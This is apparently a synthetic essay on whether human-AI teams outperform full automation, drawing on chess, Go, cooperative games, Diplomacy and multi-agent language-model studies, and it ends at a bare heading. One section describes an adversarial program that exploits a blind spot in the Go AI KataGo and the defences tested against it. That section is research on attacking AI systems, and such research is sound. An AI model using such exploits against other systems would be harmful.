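# Whether human-machine teams outperform fully automated AI on open-ended real-world problems

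## The argument for human-machine teams, and what would count as beating full automation

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that jointly produce a decision, plan or action. A doctor who reads a scan with the help of an image classifier belongs to one, and so does a driver whose car nudges the steering wheel. The alternative is full automation, in which AI produces and carries out the result and no person contributes to the individual case. A common argument grants that AI playing alone beats everyone at chess and Go, but holds that teams do best on the problems society most needs to solve, and will go on doing best. It has four premises:

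1. AI working alone wins at narrow, rule-bound, zero-sum games, where whatever one side gains the other loses.
2. Medicine, road safety and infrastructure are open-ended (nobody can fix the goals, options or relevant facts in advance, and solutions are hard to score) and non-zero-sum (everyone involved can gain, or everyone can lose).
3. Problems of that kind need human judgment.
4. So teams are the dominant strategy in the long run.

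In game theory, a dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other players do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict their choices. In this argument, the unknown is the future of AI. For teams to be dominant, they must come out best whether AI stalls, improves slowly or improves very fast. One plausible course of development in which AI alone does better would refute the claim, and evidence that teams are ahead today covers only today's AI. The fourth step follows from the first three only if we also assume that whatever people now contribute will still be worth having when the machines are better.

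### Who has argued this way

None of the authors below states all four premises explicitly. The argument combines parts from rather different sources.

The review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* traces the hope for human-machine teams to the "man-computer symbiosis" that J. C. R. Licklider, an early computing researcher, proposed in the 1960s. It also states the third premise in its usual form, that machines remain weak at contextual reasoning and ethical judgment and that people alone cannot cope with complex, fast-changing problems.

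The popular version of the argument comes from Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He told Julian Caligiuri, in *A new definition of teaching*, that machines will always do a better job in a "closed system". In an open-ended one, where people have yet to work out how the job should be done, he said machines "will get lost" and need human direction. A year earlier, in SiliconANGLE's *AI will never surpass humans, says former chess world champion Garry Kasparov* (2018), he made the stronger claim that in an open-ended system the machine will "never" identify the right question to ask. He made this prediction about all future machines before chatbots built on large language models were widely used. In Fractal's *human decision making in the time of growing automation*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer similarly distinguishes stable situations,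 where tomorrow will probably resemble today, from ill-defined ones full of uncertainty. He says AI's successes are in the stable ones.

Kasparov has also offered a rule of thumb that people often cite in favour of teams. He told Communications of the ACM that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working is far superior to a strong player with a machine and a worse way of working, and he was sure that this holds in every field where people and machines cooperate. He may be right, but the rule compares teams with each other, not with a machine working alone.

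*How To Become A Centaur* (Nicky Case, 2018) is the fullest popular statement of the argument for half-human, half-AI teams, or "centaurs". Case argues that most of the world is non-zero-sum, so humans and AI can both win, and that people are wrong to picture their relation to AI as a chess game, in which one player's win is the other's loss. Case also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so a grandmaster paired with a chess program can beat either alone. Grandmasters are good at long-term strategy and poor at looking through millions of possible moves, while chess programs are the reverse. Case grants that AI may catch up on the human dimensions too, but cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem from machine learning, according to which no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. Case concludes that every intelligence has to specialise, so people may keep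 an edge somewhere.

This last step is weak because the theorem averages over every possible problem, including endless ones with no pattern that nobody will ever need to solve. It does not imply that people will be the better specialists in diagnosis or driving, and it limits human brains and human-machine teams just as much as software. Case's essay also uses "non-zero-sum" for the relation between people and AI, whereas the second premise applies the word to the problems themselves, and the two uses are easily confused. The blog Healthcare Economist similarly wrote of medicine that the advent of AI "is not a zero sum game", which may well be true even if a hospital could get its best diagnoses from software alone.

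Research on cooperation supports the second premise better. Iyad Rahwan, then a professor at MIT, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* that "Most human interaction is not zero sum" and called this a blind spot of ambitious AI projects. He wanted more work on software that learns to cooperate with people. His remark drew on a study he co-wrote, *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017). The researchers built a learning algorithm called S# and had 66 volunteers play three simple repeated games, either with each other or with S#, through a screen that hid who the partner was. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. When players could send ready-made messages before each round, mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and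 between a person and S#.

The best pairs, though, were two copies of S#. Many people broke off cooperation that was going well, which almost always lowered their payoffs, and a sizable share broke their promises, while the algorithm usually did what it had proposed. Three small games are weak evidence about hospitals and roads, and each player sought their own payoff, so the pairs were not quite teams in the sense used here. Still, the non-zero-sum setting gave people no advantage in these games and, if anything, favored the machines.

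The wider research programme on cooperative AI also makes a case for AI that cooperates well, which is different from a case for keeping people in each decision. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) holds that pure conflict is rare in the real world and that most interactions mix common and conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) counts driving and pandemic preparedness among the problems of cooperation. In one of its examples, a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and a second car will make room only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in its lane. Both gain if the promise is credible, and the example does not require a person to drive either car.

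In *AI for policy*, Dorobantu and Margetts (2021) argue for human-machine teams in public policy. They start from the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and urge governments to drop the story of humans against machines. They want AI to help officials simulate a policy before adopting it, forecast demand for a new hospital or power plant, tailor treatment plans, and predict which water pipe is likely to crack. Nearly all their examples concern what software can add to an official's work. They address whether people add anything to the software only once, reporting that models detect online hate speech much better when human annotators work alongside them.

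The most careful recent statement of the argument is in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026). Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues write that AI alone often excels at well-defined, highly structured tasks, while people retain an advantage in open-ended, strategic tasks rich in unspoken context. They expect teams to gain most between these extremes, in prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty, where people and AI make different mistakes. Their account differs slightly from the four-premise argument because a problem can be so open-ended that the team's main rival is a person working alone, rather than AI alone. They also concede that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes.

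Case, and Cecile Paris and Andrew Reeson of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, presented chess as proof that a team could beat the best machine, but the argument's first premise now concedes that machines play chess better without human help. Bruce Schneier, who writes on security and technology, argues in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that many tasks will have an "intermediate period" in which the combination is best, after which the best AI will probably win alone on questions of fact. He would "in a second" choose the more accurate machine to read a cancer test. He would leave conflicts of value, such as immigration policy, to people because they have no factual answer. He therefore accepts something like the third premise for questions of value but rejects the fourth for questions of fact, which seem to include much of medicine and road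 safety.

### Augmentation and synergy

Testing whether a team beats full automation requires three scores on the same cases: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, name two results that people tend to confuse. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Many papers call synergy "complementarity".

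Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, an AI system gets 85 of the same patients right, and the doctor using the AI gets 80. The AI has raised the doctor's accuracy by ten percentage points, which is augmentation. But the AI alone would have got five more patients right, so the doctor's involvement lowered accuracy and there is no synergy. The doctor may still have caught some of the AI's mistakes, for example by correcting 4 of its 15 wrong answers while overriding 9 that were right. A study that compared only doctors with and without the AI would show the gain of ten but miss the loss of five.

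Steyvers and Kumar (2023) explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that augmentation is easy to find because, in many studies, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Those people could improve simply by always following its recommendations. Steyvers and Kumar then ask why, legal and ethical considerations aside, a person should take part at all.

Experiments have found both augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation only. At classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. Across the 106 experiments in their review, teams on average beat people alone but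 not the better of the person or the AI working alone.

Even careful writers switch between the two standards. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) call on developers to test AI in teams with people, because they think testing AI alone pushes the field towards replacing human workers. Their central question is how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with an AI's help, which is a measure of augmentation. Later they ask whether the team can do what neither member could do alone, which is synergy. Their argument is about how developers should test AI, and it would hold even if teams usually did worse than full automation.

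The three-way comparison also has limits. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot perform without the other, and teams might look better there. The comparison also needs a score, and open-ended problems are by definition hard to score, so the test is easiest to run on tasks where proponents of teams claim the least advantage for them.

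### Forms a team can take

"Team" covers several quite different arrangements, and a result about one of them may not carry over to another.

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. This puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, correct or complete the AI's output before it takes effect. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People who say that experiments have gone badly for human-machine teams are mostly talking about this arrangement.

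Under delegation, by contrast, each case or part of a task goes to either the person or the AI, not both. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of a bank where AI scores loan applications for risk and human officers decide the borderline ones. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues gathered assigned separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance. Delegation also makes the comparison with full automation less clear. If the bank's software settles the clear applications without an officer, those decisions are fully automated, even though the bank's overall results come from a team.

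A person can also supervise the AI, watching it act and stepping in when something goes wrong. Steyvers and Kumar mention advanced driver assistance, where the driver must know when to take over from the car. No one approves each movement of the wheel beforehand, so there is no human in the loop in the strict sense, and supervision works only if the driver notices problems in time.

The machine can also correct the person. Paris and Reeson describe lane-keeping systems, which follow the road markings with a camera and adjust the steering if the car seems to be drifting out of its lane. If the driver is deliberately steering away, the system stops adjusting. The driver does the work and the machine catches lapses of attention, the reverse of a person supervising a machine.

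If a team is defined too broadly, teams beat full automation by definition. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a driverless car shares the road with human drivers, while operators monitor the fleet and regulators set policy, so they call its deployment a human-AI system. On that view hardly anything is fully automated, and nobody could find a case of full automation beating a team. The definition given at the start applies to each individual case. Engineers who design a car and officials who license it are not members of a team on a given trip, but a remote operator who tells the car how to get round a blocked junction is.

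The record of human-machine teams in chess and Go tests the first premise. The questions of what zero-sum structure explains and whether open-ended problems favour people bear on the second and third. The conditions under which a team can beat its better member, and evidence from experiments, clinics, roads and infrastructure, test whether human judgment improves results on problems that need it. The fourth premise depends on the reasons for human involvement that accuracy scores leave out, and on whether any advantage for teams can last as AI improves.

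## Human-machine teams in chess and Go

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess, and writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the aim was "the highest level of chess ever played". The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the computers seem to have offset much of Kasparov's advantage.

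León hosted more of these events until 2002. They couldn't have proved that a person and a computer together could reach a level neither could reach alone, because both sides had a computer and no computer played by itself. *The Rise and Fall*, a web history of the format, says they did prove this.

### The freestyle tournaments

Between 2005 and 2008, the chess server Playchess ran eight "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed human-machine teams to be compared with machines alone. Anyone could enter with any help they liked, and a chess program (an "engine") could enter with no human help.

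Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, were the favourites in the 2005 Freestyle tournament. One, with 16 processors, played alone and scored 3.5 out of 8 in the main event, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The other had 32 processors and some human intervention, and scored 4, though its owners had installed a barely tested version two days before the start. An unknown entrant called ZackS scored 6.5, a point ahead of everyone else.

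ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, roughly 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. They used three ordinary computers. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

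Kasparov drew his well-known conclusion about process from this result. The version in his essay goes further than the one he gave Communications of the ACM, because it also ranks the weak player's team above a strong computer alone. That was probably true in 2005, but the evidence is thin, consisting largely of eight games by one unaided Hydra and one short final. The Hydra that had human help scored only half a point more than the one without, which fits his view that adding a person is not enough.

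*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that human-machine teams consistently took first place in the freestyle chess series, although engines were already stronger than any person. The teams' advantage may have been shrinking by 2007. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own won the qualifying stage of the sixth event, which had 112 entrants.

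Knowledge of engines seems to have mattered more than chess skill. Cramton also qualified for the final of the eighth event, and ChessBase's report on the qualifiers lists several with links to the engine Rybka. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), as summarised by Shoresh and Loewenstein, compared the same people's results in ordinary tournaments and in freestyle chess and found no correspondence.

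### What the human partner added

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then explored different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. Stephen had played over 10,000 engine games on the server, and the pair knew how each program tended to judge particular kinds of position. In one game of the final, nearly every engine recommended a pawn move. They moved their queen instead, to push Dobrov's queen off a good square, and they won.

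Part of their edge came from knowing their human opponent's habits and had little to do with the engines' weaknesses. Dobrov's past games suggested that he seldom played the Najdorf defence, so when he surprised them with it, they guessed that he would follow its main line and steered him into a variation that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games.

They also named an "ability to surpass the horizon effect" among their strengths. An engine of that period searched possible moves to a limited depth and scored the resulting positions, so it missed anything decisive that happened later. To save time, it also stopped examining moves that looked bad early in the search. A person could get around both limits by playing the suspicious moves on the board and starting a new search from there.

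Jon Edwards, an American who later became world correspondence champion, overruled the engines in a game that began in 2017. Correspondence players have days for each move, and the rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allow engines. On his twelfth move, Edwards put a bishop on a square where it appeared he would lose a piece. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) writes that engines kept rating the move as losing for days. But four moves later White can win by force with a bishop sacrifice that Edwards had already written a book about. When he gave the engines that later position, they also rated it as winning for White.

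In another game, the engines misjudged an endgame. They favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but Edwards knew the pawn was worthless because Black could set up a blockade and draw. He played a rook move that led to a different endgame, and won it. He describes the game in his ICGA Journal article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, to show what used to be possible.

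Newer engines, such as Leela and recent versions of Stockfish, score positions with neural networks trained on enormous numbers of games. They evaluate positions much more accurately than older engines, so people have less to correct. When Edwards checked his old wins with them, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He thinks the main hope left for people may be very slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where a plan can extend further ahead than even a modern engine can search. He tried this in the world championship final. It took him 37 moves to induce his opponent to push one pawn one square, and he believed he could force the next push as well. But that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules, so he changed plans. The game was still drawn.

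### Correspondence chess today

Wins have nearly disappeared from the finals of the correspondence chess world championship. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has counted the results of every final up to the 32nd. Its figures for the 24th and 29th finals match ICCF's own tables, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. The figures for the 33rd final come from ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

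| Final | Years | Games | Decisive games | Share decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 83 | 63% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 62 | 46% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 35 | 26% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 13 | 10% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 9 | 7% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 15 | 11% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 17 | 13% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 10 | 7% |

The small recovery in decisive games after the 30th final is mostly misleading. In the 32nd, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four of the 120 games among the other sixteen finalists were decisive. Edwards took the title with two wins, one of them against that player. By his own account, one of the two came from a clerical error. In the 33rd, all ten wins followed the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov during the event, and the ten players credited with them shared the title. The 34th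 began in December 2024. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) shows that its players had finished 54% of their games by August 2026, all of them draws.

The table also casts some doubt on Edwards's explanation. He writes that neural networks transformed the game within about two years, but 90% of games in the final that began in 2015 were drawn, so older engines had already caused most of the change.

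*ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, includes both of the usual views on what the draws show about the human partner. One participant says that people no longer affect the result, except when somebody overrides the engine and blunders. Another replies that human guidance is still essential in the opening, and that the finalists draw because they have reached perfect play.

The second reply is partly convincing. Most strong players suspect that chess is a draw with best play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a team that avoids losing mistakes will at least draw, even against a far better team. If every finalist played that well, the finals would all be drawn and could no longer show whether the human partner was contributing anything.

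If an engine alone would also draw every game, a human partner can't improve its results. ICCF finals don't show whether it would, because only human-engine teams play in them. Edwards calls it a "fantasy" that someone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with correspondence players, and challenges sceptics to prove it. One of the participants on Lichess expects Stockfish would draw every game with three minutes a move, but doesn't know anyone who would take the trouble to test this.

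Edwards gives mixed evidence that the finals aren't purely mechanical. He insists that the best players don't let their computers choose their moves. But he also says that Russia finished near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept its players from getting powerful hardware, which suggests that computing power still separates teams whose players are similarly skilled.

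Organisers of engine contests now start games from lopsided openings, chosen so that one side is close to winning, and have each engine play both sides. Engines that would keep drawing from the normal starting position can then beat each other. We would learn much more from matches between teams and unaided engines under these conditions than from more draws.

### A simulated chess team

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied the question using software in place of the human player. They used Maia, a program trained only on human games to play as people do, at the level of a strong club player. Its partner was a version of Leela that learned only by self-play. The team played any move both programs chose, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish from 500 openings, playing each opening once as White and once as Black. A draw counted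 as half a win.

In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong. Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. Choosing between them at random gave a score somewhere in between. The researchers then tried three better managers:

- A strong chess engine, which judged the two suggested moves, raised the team to 48%. Giving that engine much more time to search raised the score only to about 50%.
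- A network trained on the results of the team's games reached 54%. It saw the position but not the suggested moves, so it had to learn which partner to trust in which positions.
- An "oracle", which could try out each move against the actual opponent before choosing, reached 80%.

Two players of similar strength can therefore gain a lot from each other, and knowledge of one's partners can matter more than skill at chess. The strong engine apparently chose moves that it could have followed up well but its weaker teammates couldn't. However, that engine would have scored 94% playing for itself with the longer search, so its owner would have done far better to let it play than to have it manage the other two.

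The second experiment more closely resembles a person using a modern engine. The researchers kept Maia fixed and paired it with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone scored about half. The engine and the trained network both still improved on Leela alone when paired with the weakest version, but neither did with the two stronger ones. The oracle still achieved considerable gains, mostly by following Maia on a few very important moves.

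Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as evidence that even a much weaker partner can contribute. That is fair, but the oracle had access to the opponent's program, which no player has in a real game. They also looked for simple signs of when to trust Maia, such as the number of pieces left or the shape of the pawns, and found that none was much use by itself. A person may be better than these managers at noticing the rare moment to intervene, but the study included no human participants.

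### The blind spot in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

The attacking program was poor at Go in general. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that people beat it easily, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beat people. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, without a computer's help.

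KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defense, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defenses protected against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three.

This is good evidence that a program can be far stronger than any person on average and still make errors that a person can recognise, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. A person who knew about the rings could override KataGo at the right moment. But the gain in ordinary games would be small, since opponents who don't know the trick seldom create the position. A program discovered the weakness, and Pelrine learned it from that program.

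The corrector does not have to be human either. Chess also has odd positions that people can reason out but superhuman engines get wrong. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite one proposed remedy, a team made up entirely of programs that play in different ways.

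## What zero-sum and non-zero-sum structure does and does not explain

Proponents of human-machine teams contrast zero-sum games, which AI wins alone, with non-zero-sum problems, where they expect it to need people. The contrast has some basis. The strongest chess and Go programs owe much of their skill to self-play, in which an AI trains by playing against copies of itself. Self-play has a mathematical guarantee in two-player zero-sum games that it lacks in most other games.

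### The minimax theorem

The guarantee comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. It covers games with two players, a finite number of moves, and payoffs that always sum to zero. Players may choose at random, as when someone plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Let E(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. The theorem is that

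max over x of [min over y of E(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of E(x, y)] = v

On the left, the first player picks the strategy with the best worst case. In the middle, the second player picks the strategy that most limits what the first can get. Because the two numbers are equal, the first player can secure an average of at least v against any opponent, and the second can keep that average from exceeding v. This number is called the value of the game, and it is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Any such pair of strategies forms an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

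These equilibria are also interchangeable. Suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. x₁ earns at least v against any strategy, so E(x₁, y₂) is at least v. No strategy earns more than v against y₂, so E(x₁, y₂) is also at most v. x₁ therefore earns v against y₂, just as it does against y₁, so a program that has learned one equilibrium doesn't need information about which one its opponent has learned.

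*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains that self-play finds an equilibrium if it converges. In a two-player zero-sum game, that is enough to make a program safe against strangers, including people whose games it has never seen, because their mistakes can only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how cooperation differs with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI makes a move that should earn it 3 points, but it gets 7 because the person replies badly. In the cooperative game, the AI makes a move that should earn both players 8 points, but both get 1 because the person replies badly.

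An equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Real programs also only approximate an equilibrium, which is why KataGo could be far stronger than any person and still lose to an amateur who knew how to exploit one of its weaknesses.

### Which side of the road

Suppose two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road. Each scores 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise.

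| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Two drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. These conventions are equally good but not interchangeable, because drivers who follow different ones score 0. Self-play will usually settle on one side by chance, and an agent that has learned to keep left scores a perfect 1 with its own copies but 0 among people who keep right. The most it can guarantee itself is an average of 0.5, by picking a side at random, which is less than the 1 it would score under either shared convention.

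More computing power doesn't help an agent choose which side of the road to drive on, since nothing in the rules of the game favours either side. The agent needs to know which side local drivers use, which it could learn by watching the traffic for a minute.

Agents can sometimes avoid this problem by reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play each settle on a 1-point lever, then fail to match agents from other training runs. The researchers' alternative, "other-play", randomly relabels equivalent options for one partner during training. Relying on arbitrary labels then no longer helps, so the agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. The driving game has no option that stands out, so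 other-play could do no better there than picking at random.

### Cooking and card games with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for every soup they serve. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used them to train a simple model that imitates human play. One agent then trained with this human model as its partner, while others trained only with AI partners. When 60 people each played with one kind of agent, the agent trained with the human model did significantly better overall. It clearly beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in two.

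The self-play agents developed rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited for soup from it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the partner gave way. The differences were smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because real people worked out what the agents were doing and adapted.

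But the simulations also included pairs of AI agents with no human cook, simulated or real. Two copies of a self-play agent generally scored higher than even a simulated person working with an agent trained on that exact person, because the simulated person played imperfectly. The exception was one kitchen, where an agent and the simulated person beat two self-play agents. In the other kitchens, automating both jobs would have produced the most soup.

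Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in order. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner treated it as "play your second". Other-play, which treated the colours as interchangeable, raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an extra training task.

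They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. The players averaged 15.75 with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, so playing well with other bots did not carry over to playing with people. The other-play bot had not trained on human games either, but it had fewer arbitrary habits for people to work out. The study was small and the players were not experts, but 15.75 is still well below what pairs of bots scored without people.

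AI partners have since improved. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, and they scored higher on average with CoMeDi, one of the four agents tested, than with an expert human partner.

### Mixed motives and Diplomacy

Before their experiment with the algorithm S#, Crandall and colleagues compared 25 older algorithms in repeated games where the players' interests partly conflict. Regret-minimising algorithms, the kind at the core of champion poker programs, did poorly. The best performer, S++, cooperated well with copies of itself but reached the cooperative outcome with people in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either. S# has the same strategies as S++ but can also send and respond to messages. It did better with people because the messages let them tell what it was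 going to do.

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Armies are usually too weak to advance without support, often from another player's army, so players need allies they will eventually betray. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must signal through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a bot built on human games, scored 11%, below the equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. When a DORA from one training run played against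 six copies of a DORA from another, it scored 3% to 8%. Each group had learned a way of playing that worked only if everyone else shared it. For example, an order to support an ally's move fails unless it matches that move exactly.

Seven-player Diplomacy is a zero-sum game, because the players' shares of the final score always add up to 100%, but two players can still gain together at the expense of a third. The important distinction is therefore whether a game has exactly two players with opposed interests, as the minimax guarantee requires. With three players, alliances become possible. How much this matters depends on the game, since self-play produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little use for allies.

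The remedy for Diplomacy was to keep self-play close to human habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a strategy π earns

u(π) − λ D(π, τ)

in training. Here u(π) is its expected result, τ is an imitation of human play, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the penalty for departing. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is almost pure imitation. The agent, Diplodocus, trained on the assumption that other players have a range of values of λ, and then used a low value itself, so that it understood human habits without being bound by them.

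The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one bot and six people. The better version averaged a score of 27% and ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large.

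*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an AI that played the full game, including the negotiations, without a human partner choosing its moves or approving its messages. It learned from 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included the players' messages. Each turn, it used the board and the conversation so far to predict what the others would do, chose a plan, wrote messages to fit it, and filtered out those that were nonsensical or would harm its position. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it sent 5,277 messages, scored more than double the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

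### Language-model agents in groups

These agents are now outdated, but groups of today's language models still coordinate badly, even though the models can ask about what they don't know. They also train on an enormous amount of human writing, so they already know things like which side of the road people drive on in each country.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared several people each sending their own AI agent to deal with a shared resource against one agent acting for everybody, across 77 scenarios and five recent models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings. The separate agents could message each other. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable value.

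| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | A change that helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for computing jobs | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% | A lead agent and a stated order of priority (97%) |
| Appointments at a fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions (95.3%) |

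A single agent does better partly because it is no longer in a game with other agents. It must still weigh conflicting requests, but it doesn't have to predict what partners will choose. The separate agents' failures had little to do with ignorance of human customs. In the budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. At the clinic, patients sometimes took several calls to explain why their case was urgent. When Opus 5 agents failed to book such patients in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases.

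Anyone who has worked in a large organisation will recognise these problems and their remedies, leadership and clear rules. People wrote the instructions but didn't approve individual bookings. The study didn't test human receptionists or agents under human supervision, so its results can't show whether either would have done better.

People have a more useful role in an experiment on route choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Unlike in the driving-side game, travellers here do best by choosing differently from everyone else. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could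 have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The mixed groups also did better overall than agents alone, which is evidence for mixing people and AI, but the people were separate travellers and didn't help any agent choose its route.

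The agents lacked variety, and there are simpler ways to supply it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread out over eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.00 to 7.25 with the model Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving the whole group the same number lowered Sol's result to 5.12. Giving agents different numbers did not help with Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice whatever numbers they saw.

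### From conventions to a person in each decision

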